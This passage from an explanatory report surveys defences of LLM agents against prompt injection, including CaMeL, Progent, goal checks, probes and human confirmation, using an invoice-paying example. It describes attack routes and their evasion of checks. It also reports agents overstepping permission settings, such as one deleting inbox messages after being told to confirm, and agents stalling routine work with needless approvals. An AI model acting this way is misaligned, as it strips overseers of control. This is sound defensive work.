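*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. Branch steering doesn't breach CaMeL's control-flow guarantee, because both branches were in the original plan. The paper extends CaMeL to groups of agents by keeping untrusted data out of the instructions that one agent gives another's planner. A supplier's delivery note could then influence a value that the delivery-matching agent returns, but it couldn't become an instruction to the invoice assistant.

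### How much work CaMeL completes

Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark" for security, but that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. CaMeL's utility results were less favorable in a 2026 test by Nikolaou and colleagues, who ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks.

| Workplace | Tasks | CaMeL completed | Both systems blocked | Both systems failed |
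|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 97 | 49 | 17 | 22 |

In the other nine tasks, the extension succeeded and CaMeL didn't, mostly because CaMeL blocked the plan.

CaMeL completed about half the tasks. Both systems failed 22 tasks because their plans didn't do what the user had asked, and Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger planning models to reduce these failures. A better model wouldn't necessarily help with the 17 tasks that both systems blocked. There were no attacks, so these blocks stopped legitimate work. They were especially common in banking, the setting most like the invoice assistant's. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and a rule against untrusted recipients would stop that payment.

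These figures probably overstate the loss in practice, because a product could ask the user to approve a blocked action instead of refusing it. The comparison also didn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many of the 97 tasks Haiku would have completed without CaMeL.

#### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL checks tool calls against its policies one at a time, as the program runs. Because the plan is a program, other software can also check it before anything runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a map of its possible runs and checks that map against rules about the order of steps. The company could use it to require the ledger check to happen before any payment. That rule would reject a plan altered by the kind of memory attack Xu and colleagues tested, in which a planted policy changed the order of an agent's steps. When a plan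 breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner a run that breaks it and requests a new plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT adds a kind of check, but it is little evidence of how often real plans are unsafe. CaMeLoT can't replace CaMeL because it covered only 22 of 28 CaMeL policies. The other six depended on facts known only at run time, such as who can read a file.

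CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, including one that allows only listed side effects. This comes closest to constraining the objective itself. A language model proposes the rules and ordinary code translates them into logic, so the rules could still be wrong if the model misinterprets the request.

### Permissions that follow the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it goes but limits which tools it can call and with what inputs. A language model writes the first set of permissions from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software checks every call against the current permissions and blocks anything they don't cover.

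Let *L*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A proposed replacement *P′* is a narrowing if

*L*(*P′*) ⊆ *L*(*P*)

which means that it allows nothing new. Progent applies narrowings automatically. A policy that would allow new calls is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, determines which kind each update is, so the decision doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

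Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, which requires an expansion of the policy. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the permission to messages sent to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this instruction fools the model that updates the policy, the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

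On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents lost little utility on either benchmark. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. A person can decide whether to approve each expansion, or an automatic setting can deny or accept all of them, though accepting them all would give up the guarantee.

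Narrowing a permission can still help an attacker. Suppose the invoice assistant starts with permission to pay any account, and an attacker's email claims to give Harlow's new bank details. The model might narrow the permission to the attacker's account, and Progent would automatically apply the change, since it allows fewer payments. The assistant could then pay the attacker without breaking the guarantee. The first policy therefore has to be tight enough to prevent this, which here means limiting payments to accounts in the ledger.

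*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people often get these policies wrong. It also notes that Progent controls only tool calls. Limits on tool calls alone might not have stopped EchoLeak.

### Tying each input to its source

Some newer systems specify where each input to an action must come from, without fixing the whole program. *SIEVE* (2025) builds a graph of the expected steps from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It ties an input either to a value in the request or to a named field in the result of an earlier step. The manager's request contains no account numbers, so the graph would have to tie each payment to the account field of a ledger lookup. If the assistant proposed a different number, a simple comparison would show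 the mismatch. SIEVE passes cases the comparison can't settle to a further check.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes IntentCap, which assigns each part of a decision to one authorised source. Its checker accepted no unsafe actions among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from four benchmarks. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 separate checks for legitimate actions.

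The researchers then merged all four of IntentCap's source categories into a single trusted context, much as an ordinary agent does. The checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94%. When they merged only two categories, it still wrongly accepted 43% to 50% in the cases they report. This is good evidence that the protection comes from keeping sources separate.

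The zero result is weaker evidence about future attackers, because replayed events don't change in response to the checker. An attacker who understood IntentCap would look for a field whose authorised source can contain text from outsiders. For the invoice assistant, this might be the ledger's description of goods, which staff copy from supplier documents.

### What the guarantees assume

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the protection CaMeL offers. If a program labels some data as untrusted, changing that data can't influence any value that the program tests and finds trusted. For a program *F* with trusted input *t*, and any two untrusted inputs *u* and *u′*, this means roughly that

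trusted(*F*(*t*, *u*)) = trusted(*F*(*t*, *u′*))

where "trusted" selects the values that pass the test. An attacker can rewrite an email in any way and the trusted values stay the same. The guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the wording is or how many times the attacker tries, which is why it differs in kind from a low attack success rate.

It covers only the values that a policy tests. In the paper's example, the program checks that an email's subject and body are trusted but doesn't check the recipient, whose address came from an untrusted message, so the email passes. A company with a similar policy could send a genuine document to an attacker.

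CaMeL also assumes that the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of certain tools are trustworthy. For the invoice assistant, several things could break that assumption:

- The manager pastes a supplier's email into the request, so the planner reads it as part of the task.
- Another program forges the request, as Manifold Security did with Claude for Chrome.
- The planner reads the assistant's saved notes, or the description of a malicious tool, before it writes the plan.
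- A member of staff copies the false Harlow account into the ledger.

The interpreter would enforce its policies correctly in every case, but based on a false premise. The company would also have to make sure every payment goes through the interpreter. If the assistant could run arbitrary code with access to the bank, it could bypass the policies.

### Open-ended tasks and the work of writing policies

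A fixed plan can't easily handle Alice's list of tasks. The planner can plan only the search for her email, because the rest of the task is in text that it isn't allowed to read. The same problem would arise if the manager asked the invoice assistant to "deal with whatever needs doing in the accounts mailbox". Progent can handle such tasks, but only by asking someone to approve new permissions that an outsider's email may have prompted.

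*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., quoted in Willison, 2025) proposes designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving "arbitrary tasks" in exchange for security. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, similarly advised Atlas users that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than asking it to review their emails and take whatever action is needed.

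Even a routine job needs policies that someone has to write and maintain, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's main limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, and that he still doesn't fully understand Amazon's system for managing permissions.

The company will soon meet exceptions to the rule that payments may go only to ledger accounts, such as a supplier changing banks, a customer needing a refund, or two suppliers merging. When a supplier changes banks, staff can phone it on a known number and update the ledger, which leaves the rule intact. If they instead get tired of blocked payments and mark the accounts mailbox as a trusted source, the policy will allow a payment to the next false bank number that arrives there.

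## Checking each action against the assigned goal

A company can't write a policy for every exception in advance, but a second component can judge each action when the agent proposes it. In a goal check, this component receives the user's request and the proposed action, decides whether the action serves the request, and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Unlike a fixed plan, a goal check lets the agent change its steps after reading an email. The drawback is that the component is usually a language model, so it relies on judgement instead of the exact comparison used to enforce a rule such as allowing payments only to ledger accounts.

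*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that a check should happen at the point where an agent acts. Training a model to refuse works for harmful text because the harm is in the text itself. But a $4,200 payment is harmful only if it exceeds the authority someone gave the agent, and the payment doesn't show what that authority was.

### Three actions from the invoice assistant

Suppose the finance manager makes the usual six-word request and the assistant proposes three actions. The table shows what a checker would probably decide if it had only the request and each proposed action.

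| Proposed action | What prompted it | Likely decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the mailbox to an outside address | A hidden instruction in an invoice | Block | Attack stopped |
| Download an invoice from a supplier's website | A genuine email with a link instead of an attachment | Block or escalate | False alarm |
| Pay Harlow's approved invoice into a new account | The false email about Harlow's bank | Allow | Money lost |

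The first decision is easy, because paying suppliers never requires sending the mailbox to anyone. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a goal check that developers can add to their agents, gives a similar example, in which a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient. OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained misaligned behaviour. The default model caught 98.6% of these cases, with a false alarm rate of 1%. But the cases OpenAI describes are about as obvious as the wire transfer.

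In one experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues, agents carried out or attempted a hidden malicious goal in 78.8% of runs when it was close to the user's task, compared with 12.2% when it wasn't. The malicious goals that agents pursue most often are therefore also the hardest for a checker to distinguish from the user's task.

The download is hard for the checker to judge because the manager's request doesn't mention websites. The checker can't allow all downloads, since the attack through the fake supplier portal starts with almost the same action.

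In the third case, the checker's reasoning is sound, but the checker lacks a fact. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes the same failure in an agent that installs a product because of a false claim about a competitor. The installation serves the user's stated goal, and the claim contains no instruction to detect. A goal check can catch a wrong recipient if the request names the right one, as when an agent tries to email Bob after the user asked it to email Alice, an example from *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024). The manager's request, however, names no bank accounts.

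### What the checker should read

A checker is safest when it reads nothing written by outsiders. If it reads the same emails as the agent, text that misleads the agent may also mislead the checker.

Google follows this principle in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini that vets each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback so the agent can plan again, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user. Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the agent, but argues that its job is simpler because it only has to approve or reject.

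The context a checker is missing often explains the action. Without the supplier's email, for example, the checker can't determine why the assistant is trying to visit the supplier's website. Isolation is also incomplete, because an action can contain an outsider's words, such as a payment reference copied from an invoice. Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic directly.

Other designs give the checker more to work with:

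- AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's objective. Reading the reasoning can expose a hijack before the agent calls a tool. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a travel agent starts summarising the user's chat history for an attacker, and the check stops it before it sends anything. But an agent that has accepted an attacker's argument may repeat it in its reasoning, where the checker will read it.
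- *PlanGuard* (2026) has an isolated planner list the expected actions from the user's instruction and the tool definitions. An action that exactly matches the list passes at once, and a model judges whether certain deviations are harmless. The invoice assistant's planner couldn't list account numbers, so payments would depend on the model's judgement.
- *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives its judge the request, the proposed call, recent calls, the source of each input, and short excerpts of the untrusted text that supplied those inputs. The judge blocks a value that came from a command or a claim of authority, but allows one that came from ordinary descriptive content.

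Unlike Google's critic, Agent-Sentry's judge would have the explanation for the supplier download. The judge might still allow the payment to the false Harlow account, because an email that only states new bank details is ordinary descriptive content.

### How much the checks reduce attacks

Task Shield, the earliest of these designs, uses a language model to extract every instruction from the agent's messages, its proposed tool calls and the results that tools return. The model then scores how much each instruction contributes to each of the user's tasks, from 0 to 1. If *cᵢⱼ* is the score of instruction *i* for task *j*, the instruction fails when

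Σⱼ *cᵢⱼ* ≤ ε

where ε is a small threshold, described in the paper's main text as zero. The system blocks a failing tool call and reminds the agent what the user asked for. Any positive contribution is enough to pass, which makes the test lenient towards exploratory steps and towards attacks that resemble the task.

On AgentDojo, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest fixed attack on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 2.1%. Utility under attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%, because agents that ignored the attacker finished more of the user's work. Utility without attacks also rose, from 69.1% to 73.2%, but the difference is only four tasks out of 97, with one trial each. Banking had the highest remaining attack success rate, with 9 successful attacks in 144 cases, down from 90.

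The results for AlignmentCheck are less complete. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that AlignmentCheck alone cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 2.9%. With LlamaFirewall's input filter added, the rate was about 1.7%, and Daniel Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that the whole system reduced utility from 47.7% to 42.7%. On a private Meta dataset, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 2.5%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues called AlignmentCheck "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall* (2025).

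| Goal check | What it reads | Attack success without and with it | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, on GPT-4o | Request, agent's messages, tool calls and results | 47.7% and 2.1% | No loss of utility overall |
| AlignmentCheck | Request, agent's reasoning and actions | 17.6% and 2.9% | 2.5% false alarms on Meta's data |
| User Alignment Critic | User's goal and metadata about the action | No figures published | No figures published |

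Google Cloud says the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". Without published figures, buyers can't tell how often it vetoes hijacked actions or legitimate ones.

An attack on an agent with a goal check has to pass two stages:

P(success) = P(agent proposes the action) × P(checker allows it, given that the agent proposes it)

Dividing 2.9% by 17.6% suggests that AlignmentCheck allowed about one in six of the harmful actions it should have stopped, close to the 17% it missed on Meta's own data. The same calculation gives about one in 23 for Task Shield. The figures aren't directly comparable because the agents differed and Task Shield also warns the agent about suspicious tool results, which reduces the first factor.

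### False alarms when attacks are rare

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than a real company is likely to receive. If a share π of runs are hijacked, the share of alarms that are genuine is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR is the share of hijacked runs that the check flags and FPR is the share of harmless runs it flags by mistake. When π is small, even a low FPR produces more false alarms than real ones.

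*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) measured this for AlignmentCheck's released prompt, using recorded runs from two benchmarks. The checker received the request and the agent's tool calls, but no tool results. It ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table applies the paper's rates to 1,000 runs, of which 20 are hijacked.

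| Checker and benchmark | Hijacked runs flagged, out of 20 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 980 | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 18 | 170 | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 18 | 37 | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 17 | 217 | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 17 | 307 | 5.4% |

The better model greatly reduced false alarms on AgentDojo but increased them on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark in which about a quarter of the harmless runs are deliberately hard to classify. A company can't tell from either result how its own assistant would fare. At a hijack rate of one in 1,000, the share of alarms that are genuine would fall to about 2% even in the best row of the table.

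Longer tasks are more likely to trigger a false alarm, because Abbasi and colleagues follow AlignmentCheck's rule of flagging a run if any step looks wrong. If each step has a 1% false alarm rate and the errors are independent, a harmless run of 40 tool calls has about a 33% chance of being flagged. The checks would also add about a minute to that run, since OpenAI's default model took a median of about 1.5 seconds per check.

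The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. In Chrome, the agent may find another way to do the task, whereas a check that escalates every alarm to the finance manager uses up the manager's attention.

Abbasi and colleagues also found that detectors they trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, even though some were almost perfect on AgentDrift. AlignmentCheck, which they had not trained on either benchmark, still distinguished hijacked runs from harmless ones well. Checking whether an action serves the request therefore seems to generalise better than checking whether a run resembles past attacks. The result may somewhat overstate how well AlignmentCheck generalises, because Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo.

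### Working out what a vague request allows

Most of these errors arise because the request doesn't specify what the user would accept. Let *U* be the set of actions the user would accept and *S* the set the checker infers from the request. False alarms are the actions in *U* but not in *S*, and misses are those in *S* but not in *U*. Making the checker stricter shrinks *S*, which prevents some misses but causes more false alarms. To reduce both, the checker needs more information about *U*.

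*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies two ways to determine what the user wants. A model can infer it, or people can state it through policies, approvals and settings.

*AgentTracer* (2026) takes the first approach. Before judging any tool calls, it builds an authorised scope from the user's request, using four broad classes of action: acquiring information, processing it, modifying a system and interacting with outside parties. For the manager's request, a sensible scope would include paying suppliers and reading the ledger, but not editing it. It might also include downloading an invoice, which would prevent the false alarm in the second example. But a scope that broad could also let the assistant visit the attacker's portal.

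*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) takes the second approach, using a declared profile of the agent's purpose and constraints. Its alignment mechanism can use the profile to interpret an ambiguous request, restrict it to an authorised workflow, or block it if no acceptable version exists. The company could declare once that bank details come only from the ledger, so the manager wouldn't have to repeat it every month. The checker would then have a reason to reject the false Harlow account, if it also knew where the account number came from.

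Requests that tell the agent to find its task in a document are as hard to handle with a checker as with a fixed plan. Jia and colleagues use the example of a to-do list that includes paying an electricity bill. A checker can't confirm that the payment is legitimate without reading the list, but if it relies on the list, it has to accept items from anyone who can add them.

AgentDojo contains little of this ambiguity, so its utility figures probably make goal checks look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. Benchmarks also rarely include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. A defence can therefore score well by rejecting anything the user didn't mention.

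Li and colleagues built 60 tasks, averaging about seven steps, that all require replanning and contain at least one helpful instruction. They tested ten defences, and almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. The defences they single out are mostly filters, fixed plans and permission systems, so the results are only indirect evidence about goal checks. But the supplier's download link is the kind of instruction these tasks contain, and a checker with only the manager's six words would have trouble with it.

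### Signals inside the model

Software with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can look for signs of an attack before the agent proposes an action. *Get my drift?* (2024) compared activations before and after a model read outside data and found that the difference was strongly correlated with the model departing from the user's task.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this work to agents in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random attacked case higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across eight open models, the best probes scored 0.93 to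 0.98 on kinds of attack and task absent from their training.

These probes detect that an agent has read an injection, so a probe should flag the reserve-account invoice even if the assistant ignores it. A probe therefore can't replace a goal check, but it can trigger one or prompt the model to reconsider. When the probe detected an injection, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning into the model's reasoning. In difficult AgentDojo settings, the attack success rate fell from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B. Without the warning, the models' activations often contained evidence of the attack that didn't affect their actions.

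High AUROC scores can be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a simple classifier could score 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test using text length and position in the conversation, without access to the model. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of moments that matched an attacked moment but had no injection. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut this to 17%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82% in new ones.

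Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs its own probes, the main safeguard in its injection tests, across many of its products. A company that rents a model from a developer normally can't read its activations, but it may be able to use a probe on a different model instead. Dong and colleagues fed records of other agents' work to Qwen3-8B, and a probe on that model detected injections about as well as the agents' own probes did. Neither approach is likely to help with the email about Harlow's bank account, which contains no instruction.

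### Attackers who know about the check

The attack success rates for Task Shield and AlignmentCheck come from attacks that were not adapted to those defences, and such figures can mean little against attackers who do adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time, and human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust and can at best show that strong attempts to break it failed.

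Neither Task Shield nor AlignmentCheck was among the 12, though LlamaFirewall's input filter was. The criticism still applies to goal checks, since they rely on a model's judgement. Jia and colleagues list susceptibility to adaptive attacks as a limitation of Task Shield. Isolating the checker should make it harder to attack, because an attacker can then influence it only through the proposed action. Isolation doesn't help when the harmful action already looks legitimate, as the payment to the false Harlow account does.

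Some later evaluations include attackers who adapt, such as Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic called even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk. Dong and colleagues found that their probes still detected attacks that had been rewritten until they fooled the agent, although the attacker was not trying to evade the probes.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model, and applies it to Progent, which enforces explicit permissions. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used one weak model and one attack template, and Narisetty and colleagues say that a stronger, optimised attack remains untested.

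In November, *guardscope* (2026) described this as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, although Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent's developers had also attacked their own system. Ordinary software makes Progent's final decision on each call, so the result is weak evidence about a check in which a model decides. Only one of the 11 detector evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers, and their own tests of AlignmentCheck did not. Google says it continually attacks Chrome's agent with automatically generated malicious sites, but it hasn't published how often those attacks succeed.

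## Human confirmation of consequential actions

In human confirmation, software pauses the agent, shows a person the proposed action and lets the agent continue only if the person agrees. When the invoice assistant proposes to pay Harlow Paper's false new account, the email that misled it is still in its context, but the finance manager may never have seen that email. Asking the manager to confirm the payment moves the decision outside the agent's context before the company sends any money. OWASP recommends such approval for high-impact actions, and some goal checks pass doubtful cases to a person.

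The manager also has advantages over any checker, such as knowing what the six-word request meant and being able to phone Harlow. But the manager decides from what is on the screen, often in the middle of other work. Confirmation therefore depends on the prompt appearing at the right moment and on the manager noticing the problem. It also protects the company only if the system carries out the action it showed.

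### Which actions products ask about

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the rules for Operator, an early web-browsing agent. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Operator was meant to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI trained it to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades, so it would have turned down the invoice assistant's job. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused Operator when the user became inactive or left the page.

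Part of Operator's system prompt is more specific. It told the agent to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion, a message or an account change, but not before intermediate steps like adding items to a cart. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* credits Johann Rehberger with obtaining this text. Under this rule, the invoice assistant could read emails and check the ledger without asking, but would ask before each payment. OpenAI kept confirmations, refusals and watch mode when it moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025.

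By 2026, products varied more. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June.

| Agent | How it handled permission |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that needed permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and used Gmail without asking |
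| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional automatic reviewer |
| Claude chatbot | Usually asked under its "Needs approval" setting, but sometimes approved actions itself |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Asked for access to folders, which the user couldn't later revoke in the app |

In one test, Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" over the only other settings, "Always allow" and "Blocked", but the Claude chatbot still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. Not asking was reasonable because a draft is easy to delete, but a user who chose that setting would expect to be asked.

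Google's agent in Chrome can return control to the user after its separate critic has repeatedly rejected an action. Suspicion triggers this handoff, whereas Operator's rule applied to every purchase.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or modifying files. Both are routine in coding, so the rule produced far more prompts than a rule about purchases would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these approval decisions a day. In August, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default on its individual and team plans.

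A rule based on immediate harm can miss an action that causes harm later. Saving a note is trivial and easy to reverse, but the note that Harlow's invoices need no approval led to a payment three months afterwards. If the payment itself required confirmation, the company would have a second chance to stop the attack.

### How reliably agents ask

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. On a set of synthetic examples, it also refused 94% of the tasks it was meant to refuse.

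To estimate the benefit, OpenAI gave a version without safeguards 100 typical tasks. It made 13 mistakes, five of which were hard to reverse or potentially severe, such as sending an email to the wrong person. According to OpenAI, safeguards, mainly confirmations, reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. If confirmations alone did this, and the agent asked for confirmation on 92% of the mistakes, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about. Studies of people reviewing agents' actions have found much lower rates.

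The 92% figure also comes from ordinary tasks, not attacks. Operator asked for confirmation because it was trained and prompted to, so the model deciding whether to ask was the same one an attacker might mislead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. A payment tool that won't run without a person's approval is more dependable, because the model doesn't control whether the person is asked.

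Operator also had a separate monitor that paused the task when the screen seemed to contain an injection and asked the user what to do. It missed one of 77 attempted injections and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. If false alarms were independent, a harmless task of 100 screens would have about a 29% chance of triggering at least one.

Newer results measure something different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browser and office settings. Tenten gives figures for an OpenAI test of unintended behaviour when agents use a computer:

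| Model | Without Auto-Review | With Auto-Review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-Review, OpenAI's automated check of proposed actions, removed about four-fifths of Sol's unintended behaviour but only a quarter of Astra's, perhaps because Astra's remaining errors are harder to recognise. An agent can do well on this test by asking for confirmation, refusing or never proposing the harmful action. The results therefore show large progress in behaviour, but they don't show whether Astra asks more reliably than Operator did.

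An agent could score 100% on Operator's test by asking for confirmation before every action, but this would soon frustrate its user. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers whose agents request unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work.

### The protection arithmetic

The share of harmful actions that confirmation stops is

P(stopped) = P(prompt appears | harmful action) × P(person rejects it | prompt appears)

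where both probabilities refer only to harmful actions. If 90% of them trigger a prompt and reviewers reject half of those, confirmation stops 45%. More than half still get through.

If a payment tool always required approval, the share of harmful actions sent for review would rise to 100%, but the share blocked would rise only to 50% because reviewers would still reject only half of them. If 90% were sent for review and reviewers rejected 80% of those, 72% would be blocked. Software can easily require approval for every payment the invoice assistant makes, so most of the remaining risk is that the reviewer will approve a harmful one.

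Asking for confirmation of more actions can tire the staff who review them, so that they reject a smaller share of the harmful ones. Suppose a company requires confirmation for every action, and its tired staff reject, and so stop, only 5% of the harmful ones. If it required confirmation for only the riskiest actions, including 80% of the harmful ones, and staff rejected half of the harmful actions they reviewed, confirmation would stop 40% of all harmful actions.

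### What a high approval rate means

By March 2026, users were approving 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%. These rates are weak evidence of approval fatigue, although they are often cited as such, because approving a harmless action isn't a mistake. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, barely less than the 100% approved by someone who never reads them.

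Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that an approval rate this high suggests many people click without reading. By contrast, it reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that people do read plans. But a developer may reject a plan because it is a poor way to write the program, so the 39% is weak evidence that people catch more danger when they review plans.

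The settings people choose are better evidence that permission prompts annoy them. About 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks for a time or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience, according to Anthropic research reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a figure The Decoder also reports. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research. But interruptions also became more common, from 5% among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

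These findings fit together if experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Anthropic notes that part of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Watching suits programming, where a developer can usually undo a bad edit, but it is a poor way to supervise payments because the money may be gone before the manager interrupts.

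*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Someone asked to approve "python3 setup.py", for example, can't tell what the script will do, however carefully they read the prompt. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how often approval fails, but they show that inattention isn't the only cause.

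### Whether people catch harmful actions

Research on security warnings gave reason to doubt human confirmation long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this research. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people looked at or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent boxes out of habit when they resemble familiar ones. But Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design, so habituation isn't a fixed limit.

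To measure how often people fail to catch a harmful action, researchers have to plant one and see who approves it. Approval rates vary widely across recent studies.

| Study | What people had to catch | Share who caught it, or share of actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues, 303 people | Deception by a compromised agent | 8.6% noticed it, 2.7% identified it correctly |
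| Yan, 34 people approving every action | Actions outside the assigned task | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 20 people with an ordinary prompt | Actions that broke the user's instructions | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 20 people with the fullest prompt | Actions that broke the user's instructions | 75.8% |

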